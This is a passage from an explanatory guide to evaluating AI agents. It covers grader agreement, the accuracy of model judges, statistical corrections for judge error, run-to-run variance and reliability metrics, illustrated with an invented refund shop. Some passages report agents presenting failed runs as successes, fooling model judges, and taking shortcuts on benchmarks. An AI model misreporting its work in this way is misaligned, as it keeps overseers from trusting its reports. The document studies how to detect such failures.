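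*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found a leak in the tau-bench software through trace analysis. An example agent supplied with the benchmark had real test tasks among the worked examples in its instructions. The researchers noticed this only after they had finished evaluating the agent, and they removed the results.

Pass-or-fail grading also treats all failures alike. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, and a pass rate counts these errors the same as a refund that is off by a dollar. Passes can also differ in quality. Kirgis and colleagues also cite research by Whitfill and others in which software project maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed the programming test SWE-bench.

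When there are thousands of traces, model judges do most of this reading, and they answer vague questions such as "did the agent cheat?" poorly. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading examples, and then narrowing the question to specific conditions that determine whether a trace counts. People then grade a fresh set of traces to check the judge's labels. The next step is to compare how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. If nearly all the shortcuts occur in failed runs, they haven't inflated the score by much.

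### Work that only an expert can grade

Some jobs have no final state that a program can check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

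The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one bug in the surrounding software. A program that checked whether the experiments had run and whether the results could be reproduced would probably have passed both papers. The original authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to small or hand-picked data and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. For example, one agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed.

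The agents could also consult AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults but listed the fatal ones among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats. Their own review tool never accepted either paper, though it mostly returned a "weak reject", milder than the experts' verdicts. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a good one.

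The study covers only two papers. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which might have made them harder to please. Some of the researchers who ran the study disclose that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team has published the reviews, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same faults. The evidence is enough to show that an agent can finish the engineering without finishing the research, but not enough to estimate a failure rate.

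### Blinding, double grading and kappa

Several things can influence a human grader, including knowing who did the work. The shop already cuts each trace off at the decision to prevent outcome bias. It should also hide which version of the agent produced the trace, what other graders thought, and what the model judge decided. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts graded 100 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. They had the same information as the judges, including the changes to the database, so any disagreement couldn't be due to one side having seen more.

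Double grading means that two people grade the same decisions independently. Suppose two of the shop's staff each grade the same 200 decisions:

| | Second grader: wrong | Second grader: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| First grader: right | 6 | 174 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They agree on 188 decisions, or 94%. But since both call 90% of decisions right, they would often agree even if they graded at random. By chance alone, both would say "right" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "wrong" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually fill:

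kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 94% agreement, and 82% expected by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If half of the decisions had been wrong, the same 94% would have given a kappa of 0.88, so the percentage of agreement is hard to interpret without the share of decisions that were wrong. Kappa is also uncertain in small samples. With 200 decisions, the 95% interval here runs from about 0.5 to 0.85.

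Human graders often agree less than one might expect. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students graded 931 runs by phone agents as successes or failures, with two to four students per run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time. Because about half of the runs were successes, this corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.77.

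Peer review does much worse. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, which gives a kappa of about 0.33.

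If kappa between graders is low, the shop should review its written standard before it blames the agent. The 12 disagreements in the table show where to look. The graders should record their verdicts before discussing them, because discussing a case first leaves a single answer and no evidence that the case was doubtful.

### How well model judges agree with people

In some recent comparisons, model judges agreed closely with human graders. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, the judge matched people on 95.7% of individual grading criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), judges with notes on how to grade each task reached kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports some lower values, with kappa ranging from 0.64 to 0.86 on one set of traces, depending on which quality the judge assessed. For *iOSWorld* (2026), four people graded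 128 runs between them, and the judge's kappa with each person was at least 0.64.

Some of these results are less impressive than they look. *iPrefBench* had only one person grade each run, so we can't tell whether two people would have agreed any better. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* counted a case as agreement with the judge whenever a person called it ambiguous. The judges also had detailed criteria that someone had to write for each task.

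Other studies are much less encouraging. No judge in *AgentRewardBench* had a precision above 70%, so experts considered at least 30% of the runs that each judge called successful to be failures. Advani tested whether judges could distinguish real successes from failures that the agent had presented as successes. The test used AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Five judge models, tried with several sets of instructions, never scored above 0.65, even when they had the full description of the agent's task.

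The studies used different tasks, models and measures, and the judges in the two discouraging ones are no longer current, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from older judges and how much from harder questions. But it seems easier to check whether an agent asked for a receipt than to notice that a confidently worded report is untrue, and a refund agent's operator cares about both.

Advani also found that the judges scored runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the runs contained words of completion, regardless of what had happened. Removing the last message didn't solve the problem, and neither did a checklist or an instruction to go step by step. On AppWorld, a test where the agents send no closing message, the judges seemed to give credit for long sequences of actions. A simple program that counted words and short phrases did better than the judges on tau2-bench,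 scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but it had learned from hundreds of labelled failures. This is a single-author workshop paper, and an independent repeat would be welcome.

A judge may also favour models from its own family. *iOSWorld* tested this on 32 runs by an OpenAI model and found that a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than an OpenAI judge did, but 32 runs are too few to settle the question. As earlier sections mentioned, judges also overlook bad reasoning behind a right answer and lean towards scores they have already seen.

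Long traces are also harder to grade. According to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a judge that grades each step of a computer-use agent has to work out which part of the task the step was for, whether that part was possible at the time, and whether the step helped. It may have to do this for hundreds of steps. An operator can reduce the judge's work by checking some facts with a program. The shop, for example, can have a program check whether the refund went out and give the judge the answer along with the trace.

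### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the example shop uses a model judge to grade all 2,000 decisions the agent makes in a week. The judge flags 70% of the wrong decisions and 8% of the right ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Right decisions | 144 | 1,656 | 1,800 |
| Total | 284 | 1,716 | 2,000 |

The judge flags 284 decisions, or 14.2%, while the true error rate is 10%. About half of its flags are false, because there are 1,800 right decisions and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags. Its verdict is correct on 89.8% of decisions, slightly below the 90% that a judge would get by never flagging anything. Its kappa is 0.52.

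If the shop knows how often the judge errs in each direction, it can work backwards. Let e be the true error rate, c the share of wrong decisions that the judge catches, f the share of right decisions that it wrongly flags, and q the share of all decisions that it flags. Flags come from both groups, so

q = c × e + f × (1 − e)

and solving for e gives

e = (q − f) / (c − f) = (0.142 − 0.08) / (0.70 − 0.08) = 10%

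Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contains the same derivation. Both papers write it for the share of right answers, so their symbols are reversed.

The shop has to estimate c and f from decisions that people have graded as well. Suppose staff grade 400 random decisions and find 40 wrong and 360 right. The judge flagged 28 of the 40 and 29 of the 360. Adapted to an error rate, the formula that Lee and colleagues give for the uncertainty is

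standard error = √( q(1 − q)/n + e² × c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − e)² × f(1 − f)/m₂ ) / (c − f)

where n is the number of decisions the judge graded, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wrong and right decisions in the human-graded set. If the judge grades ten weeks of requests, n is 20,000, and the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%.

Most of that uncertainty comes from f. If the judge flags 6% of right decisions, the corrected error rate is 12.8%, and if it flags 10% of them, the corrected rate is 7%. A sample of 360 right decisions can't rule out either value of f. Without the correction, the interval would be 13.7% to 14.7%, which is narrow but doesn't contain the true rate.

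The staff's 400 grades alone, without the judge, give a narrower interval than this, from 7.1% to 12.9%. For a judge this weak, the correction is worth using mainly when the shop has no fresh human grades, for example to estimate next month's error rate from this month's c and f. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of errors changes, as long as c and f stay the same.

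The values of c and f may change. Suppose a new version of the agent is still wrong in 10% of its decisions but writes more confidently, and the judge now catches only half of its errors. The judge flags 0.5 × 10% + 8% × 90% = 12.2% of decisions. With the old values of c and f, the correction turns this into an error rate of 6.8%, so the shop sees an improvement that didn't happen. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this way of comparing models. The correction divides any mismatch in c or f by c − f, so the weaker the judge, the larger the resulting error. A shop that compares two versions of its agent needs human grades for both.

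*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On a small set of pairs that people had also labelled, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers randomly varied both figures and the choice of papers to get an interval for the corrected result. When the model found fewer similar pairs than its false alarms alone would produce, the formula gave a negative number, and they reported zero. The corrected result assumes, as they state, that the model was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs.

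### Combining a few human grades with many judge grades

When the shop does have a fresh random sample with human grades, it can use the judge to improve the estimate instead of replacing it. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and others introduced it in 2023. The estimate starts from the human grades:

error rate = human error rate in the sample + w × (judge's flag rate on all decisions − judge's flag rate in the sample)

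Suppose the staff find 46 errors in their 400 decisions, or 11.5%. The judge flags 16.2% of those 400 but only 14.2% of all 20,000, so the sample seems to contain slightly more bad decisions than usual, and the shop should lower its estimate. The original method sets the weight w to 1, subtracting the full 2-point difference to give 9.5%. But this judge is often wrong, so a smaller weight works better. A good choice is the share of flagged decisions that are wrong minus the share of unflagged decisions that are wrong. In this example, w is 49% minus 3.5%, or about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 10.6%.

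The table compares the methods for this judge and for a better one that catches 90% of wrong decisions and flags 2% of correct ones. In both cases, staff grade 400 random decisions, the judge grades 20,000, and the true error rate is 10%.

| Method | Standard error, weak judge (points) | Standard error, better judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 2.4 | 1.0 |
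| Prediction-powered, weight of 1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With the weak judge and the best weight, 400 human grades are as informative as about 550 would be without a judge. The better judge raises that to nearly 1,400, which would save the staff some 80 hours at five minutes a decision. A judge's value depends heavily on its accuracy, which the shop can measure only with human grades, the work the judge was meant to reduce.

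Staff have to grade a random sample of the decisions the shop wants to know about. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased otherwise. If staff grade only the decisions the judge flags, they never see the 60 wrong decisions a week that it passes.

The flags are still useful for finding errors. Nearly half of the flagged decisions are wrong, compared with a tenth of all decisions, so someone reading flagged traces will find errors about five times as fast as someone reading traces at random. The shop can use the flagged decisions to learn what goes wrong and, after a person has checked each one, to correct individual refunds. It can use the random sample to estimate the error rate.

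## Repeating the runs to see how steady the agent is

A correct grade for one run shows only what the agent did that time. The invented shop also needs to know how often its refund agent would decide the same case differently if run again, and how much that variation affects its measured error rate.

### Why the same case can end differently

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random that pick is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the agent repeats itself exactly.

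Even if a model always picks the most probable token, its output can vary between runs because computers round numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A model adds up a huge number of values, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The agent's surroundings also vary, for example when a tool times out or a search returns different results.

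Once two runs differ by one token, the model has different text to continue from in each. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which a model called Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, was asked to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. A single pair of runs can't prove that the choice of verb caused the failure, but it was the first difference between them.

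Most of the compared runs began to differ within the first 1% of the trace. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at the model's usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Runs with different wording often reach the same result, though. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of tasks, passing 65% every time and failing 28% every time. Two other models had the same outcome every time on 78% to 79% of tasks.

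### How much scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They paired each model with two sets of surrounding software and two temperatures, and ran the whole test ten times for each of the 12 combinations, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A team that tests each version of its agent once could therefore see a three-point improvement even if the agent is no better.

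Temperature 0 didn't make the scores steadier. With one set of software, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, but the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point in both cases.

To detect a real improvement, a team has to run both versions several times. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of full test runs for each version is roughly

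runs = 15.7 × (standard deviation between runs / improvement)²

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures are for improvement on the same 500 tasks and don't show whether the new version would do better on others.

The study covers only open-weight models and programming, but newer models vary too. *PLE* (2026), a test of engineering work, ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times with each of seven sets of software. The model's average over all tasks was steady, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.8 points. But on a single task with the same software, the highest and lowest scores differed by 15.4 points on average, and by 30 points or more in 105 of 595 combinations of task and software. High and low results on different tasks cancel out in the average, so a steady average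 doesn't mean one customer would get the same answer twice.

### At least once, or every time

Two measures describe what happens when an agent repeats a case k times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If the agent's chance of success on a case is p, then for that case

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The score for the whole test is the average over all cases. The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate these chances from m runs, of which c succeeded:

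pass@k = average over cases of [1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = average over cases of [C(c, k) / C(m, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a case, the estimate of pass^5 is C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 0.8 to the fifth power would give 33%, but this shortcut is too high on average because a lucky set of runs raises the result more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

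The table shows two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

| Agent | Average success (pass@1) | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of tasks five times in a row. That figure would have been 0.5% if it had had a 34.4% chance on every task, and 34.4% if it had always solved the same tasks. It could therefore solve some tasks dependably and others only with luck. Luck seems to matter even more on difficult work. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and scheduling problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of 34 hard tasks at least once in three runs, but only one of them all three times.

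A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models on search, programming, reasoning and tool use. More attempts raised pass@k, but the agents often failed to identify their correct attempt, a problem the paper calls the verification gap. A programming agent with good tests can discard its failed attempts, but the refund agent has no such check, and the customer receives whatever it pays on the first attempt.

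For refunds, pass^5 is the chance that the agent would handle all five requests correctly if five customers asked for the same thing. It doesn't measure how reliably the agent handles a mix of different requests.

### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose the shop tests two agents on 100 cases drawn at random from past requests, and both get 90% right on average. One, the fixed agent, always fails the same 10 cases, while the other, the random agent, has a 90% chance of success on every case. Most real agents fall between the two, so the table also includes a mixed agent, which always fails 4 cases, fails each of another 12 half the time and always gets the other 84 right.

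| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| Mixed | 90% | 96% | 84% |

If the shop finds that the fixed agent's ten failures have something in common, such as payment by gift card, it can send all such requests to a person. The random agent's failures have no pattern, so the shop can't do this for them.

Repeating the runs also affects the precision of the 90% differently. Success rates vary for two reasons. Some cases are harder than others, and the agent's result on one case varies from run to run. If the shop tests N cases and runs each R times, then

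standard error = √( (V_between + V_within / R) / N )

V_between is the variance of p from case to case. V_within is the average of p × (1 − p), which measures how much results vary between runs of the same case. The fixed agent has a V_between of 0.09 and a V_within of 0. The random agent has values of 0 and 0.09, and the mixed agent has 0.06 and 0.03.

| Agent | 100 cases, 1 run each | 100 cases, 5 runs each | 500 cases, 1 run each |
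|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Random | 3.0 points | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Mixed | 3.0 points | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |

The shop learns nothing new about the fixed agent's error rate by running each case five times, because every repeat gives the same result. For the random agent, a repeat is as informative as a new case. For a given total number of runs, new cases are therefore never worse than repeats and usually better. When the shop runs each case once, the standard error already includes the variation between runs, so one run per case works well for estimating an average.

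### Clustered errors and intraclass correlation

A shop that runs each of 100 cases five times has 500 results, but they come in clusters of five, and results from the same case tend to agree. Putting n = 500 into the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points for all three agents, which is correct only for the random one.

The simplest correction is to average the runs for each case and treat those 100 averages as the data. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those averages divided by √100, which is 2.6 points for the mixed agent. Reworded versions of one request also form a cluster, so the shop should average them the same way.

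Intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how strongly results from the same case agree:

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 for the fixed agent, 0 for the random agent and 0.67 for the mixed one. Treating R runs per case as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1) × ICC). For the mixed agent with five runs per case, the factor is 1.9.

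Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on about 80% of problems. The median ICC was 0.74, and treating all the runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, the researchers couldn't tell the two models apart in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking.

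They also calculated how much repeats could help at most. Unlimited runs would remove V_within from the formula but leave V_between, so repeats can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + V_within / V_between. For the median model this factor was 1.34, so unlimited repeats would narrow its interval by only 14%. The models wrote each program in a single reply at a low temperature, without tools. Agents that take many steps may vary more from run to run and so gain more from repeats.

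The right interval also depends on what the shop wants to know. To estimate how an agent will do on future requests, the shop treats its 100 cases as a sample and includes both kinds of variance. To check only whether the agent's average on these same 100 cases has changed, it leaves out V_between, and the standard error is √( V_within / (N × R) ). For the mixed agent with five runs, this is 0.8 points, a third of the standard error that includes both kinds of variance. The shop can use this smaller error to check for regressions, but not to predict how many customers the agent will treat wrongly.

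ICC is less reliable as a measure of how steady an agent is. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test that involves web searches, files and reasoning. On its hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.63. The published figures imply that GPT-5's results on a given question varied more, with a V_within of about 0.09 compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o, yet the paper treats GPT-5's higher ICC as a sign that it is more consistent. GPT-4o's results varied little within or between questions because it failed nearly everything. An agent that made one random mistake in a thousand runs would also have an ICC near 0, even though its results hardly varied.

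Recording why runs fail also helps. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 20.6% of runs on three tasks were not genuine attempts, for example because the agent ran the wrong specialist model. Excluding these runs raised the ICC from 39% to 46%. The paper reports both figures because selecting runs by their results can distort the estimate.

### When to repeat and when to add cases

New cases cost more than repeats, because someone has to write and check each one. If a new case costs c_case and a run costs c_run, Zhou, Wen and colleagues give the most efficient number of runs per case as

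R = √( (V_within / V_between) × (c_case / c_run) )

Suppose the shop pays $10 for a checked case and $0.40 for a run. For the mixed agent, R is √(0.5 × 25), or about 3.5. With $1,000, the shop could run 96 cases once, for a standard error of 3.1 points, or about 86 cases four times, for 2.8 points. At 20 runs per case, it could afford only 55 cases, for 3.3 points. The exact number of runs per case matters little as long as it isn't extreme.

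The shop doesn't know V_within and V_between in advance, but it can estimate both from a pilot in which the agent attempts each case two or three times. If the agent nearly always gets the same result each time it attempts a case, the shop should spend the rest of the budget on new cases. If the results change often, more repeats are worthwhile, especially once the shop has run out of good cases.

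Some questions require repeated runs. One run per case can't distinguish the fixed agent from the random one. The shop may also care about a particular case, such as a customer trying to get someone else's address. By the same calculation as for clean traces, five clean runs of that case still leave a 95% upper limit of 45% on the chance of failure, and it takes about 300 to get the limit down to 1%.

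*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office work, shows that five runs can give only a rough estimate of an agent's average score on a task. It compared each task's average over five runs with its average over 30 in a pilot. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.92, so the order of difficulty was much the same. But the gap between a task's two averages was typically large, with a mean of 16 points, and it exceeded 30 points in 6 of the 40 tasks.

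### Four kinds of reliability

An agent that passes every repeat may still fail when a customer words the request differently. It may also be confident when it is wrong, or do serious damage in the few cases where it fails. Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge reliability, and grouped those industries' concerns into four dimensions.

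| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a case? | Average over cases of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when the wording or data format changes, or a tool fails? | Accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
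| Safety | How often does it break important rules, and how badly? | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity |

The consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money. Overall reliability is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an agent could behave well 99% of the time and cause a disaster in the remaining 1%, which an average could hide.

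The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were the 165 questions of GAIA and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench whose answer keys had passed an audit. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the traces for violations.

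Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. The table shows the lowest and highest of the 15 scores on each measure, where 1 is best.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Changed data formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Reworded requests | 0.76 | 0.96 |
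| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |

### Consistency and robustness

The agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

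An agent can be consistent without doing its job well. One that fails every run of every case would score 1 for getting the same outcome each time. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80 on this measure, while an agent that succeeds 50.3% of the time scores 0.55.

This consistency measure depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. The invented fixed agent scores 1, and the random agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, the lowest possible score for an agent that is right 90% of the time. For an agent that is right 50% of the time, the lowest possible score is 0. Two agents' consistency scores are therefore easiest to compare when their accuracy is similar.

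The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per case, the random agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because even an erratic agent sometimes gets the same result five times in a row. The formula in an earlier version of the paper made scores too low, giving every case a 0 unless all five runs agreed, and readers pointed out the mistake. Consistency scores are comparable only if they come from the corrected formula and the same number of runs.

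Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, but the test may have been too easy. The testing software made 20% of tool calls fail. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries would fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all calls would have reached the agent as failures. The score therefore doesn't measure how well an agent copes with a long outage, such as an order database going down for an hour.

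Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. The reworded versions had typos, abbreviations and fragments, much like real customers' messages. The researchers suggest that rewording matters less on tau-bench because the agent has only a limited set of actions, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may start a different web search. A refund agent also has a limited set of actions, so it may resemble the airline agent more, but the shop would have to test this with its own customers' wording.

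### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right in about 80% of the cases where it claims to be 80% sure. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right decisions than to wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure it with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Calibration is

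calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (share of cases in the group × |average confidence − success rate|)

where each group contains cases with similar confidence.

Three invented refund agents, each right in 90% of decisions, show why the two differ.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Predictability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every decision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 60% when right, 50% when wrong | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
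| 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Suppose the shop's staff can check the least confident tenth of the 2,000 weekly decisions. With the agent that always claims 90%, they have to pick 200 decisions at random and will find about 20 of the 200 errors. With either of the others, they will find all 200. Yet the always-90% agent has a higher predictability score than the one that claims 60% or 50%. The score is 1 minus what statisticians call the Brier score. It rewards both calibration and discrimination, and also tends to rise with accuracy. A shop that wants to use confidence to decide which cases to hand over should look at discrimination separately.

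In the study, calibration improved clearly in recent models, with Claude models doing best. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on the airline tasks, all the agents were overconfident to some degree, and for all except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, keeping only the most confident results was no better than keeping a random selection. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

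The agents rated themselves after seeing their own traces. The researchers chose this method because any customer of a commercial model can use it, unlike methods that inspect the model's internal calculations. Other methods might better distinguish successes from failures. Pan, Hong and Xie add that an evaluator should also compare the agent's confidence with the soundness of its reasoning. Otherwise, a refund agent would get full credit for being 95% confident in a correct refusal that it based on the wrong time limit.

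### Bounded harm

To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues count the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and grade the worst violation in each of those tasks as 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). If an agent breaks a rule in 4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5, its safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. Recent models broke the rules less often. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the main risk for a refund agent.

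According to the paper, most violations were of low to moderate severity, but ten of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker have an average severity of at least 0.5. The weights also compress large differences, since a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. In the invented shop, a $20,000 data leak costs more than 500 times as much as an average wrong decision. An operator that uses the formula should replace the weights with its own costs.

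### What the framework leaves open

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy has risen steadily. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The lag might look larger on a chart of the raw scores than it does when accuracy and reliability are measured by their distance from a perfect score. Between the lowest- and highest-ranked agents on the tracker, the failure rate falls by about 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%, while the distance from perfect reliability falls by a smaller 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13.

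The evidence comes from two tests, each run with one set of surrounding software. There are only 26 airline tasks, and running each one five times doesn't make up for the small number. GPT-4o's judgements of safety also contain errors. The researchers warn that temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy, though the programming study did not find that temperature 0 made agents steadier. The tests exclude deliberate attacks, which a refund agent is bound to face.

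Accuracy alone doesn't show how reliable an agent is, because among agents with the same accuracy, some fail on a fixed set of cases and others fail unpredictably. Some people may object that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, since it is consistent by definition and can be fully confident every time. But they reply that current agents are far from that point and that researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve. A separate measure does matter less as accuracy rises, because consistency has less room to vary. At 90% accuracy the consistency score can be anywhere from 0.64 to 1, but at 99% it can't fall below 0.96.

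Another objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that can try several routes may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that operators can change how much each measure counts, or leave out measures that don't suit the job. This works for the measure of whether an agent takes its actions in the same order each time, since the order hardly matters to a customer waiting for a refund.

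Variation in the outcome of a refund request is harder to dismiss, because two customers with the same claim should get the same answer. But consistent errors cause a harm that the framework doesn't measure. If the random agent wrongly refuses a customer, that customer can ask again and has a 90% chance of a correct decision. The fixed agent will repeat a wrong refusal every time, and if its ten failures all involve people who write in a particular dialect, that group bears all the errors. Rabanser and colleagues consider fixed failures easier to manage, which is true only if the operator finds them and sends those cases to a person.

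## Setting acceptance criteria before deployment

The invented shop can now estimate how often its refund agent errs and how much its results vary, but it still needs acceptance criteria to decide whether the agent is good enough to release. Each criterion should specify a measure, a threshold, the strength of evidence required, and what happens if the agent misses the threshold. If the consequence isn't set in advance, a team that has spent months on an agent may treat a failed test as a reason for more discussion.

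| Measure | Threshold | Evidence required | If the agent misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, compared with staff | At most 3 points below staff | 1,010 decisions by each, with the 95% lower limit above −3 points | Staff keep deciding all requests |
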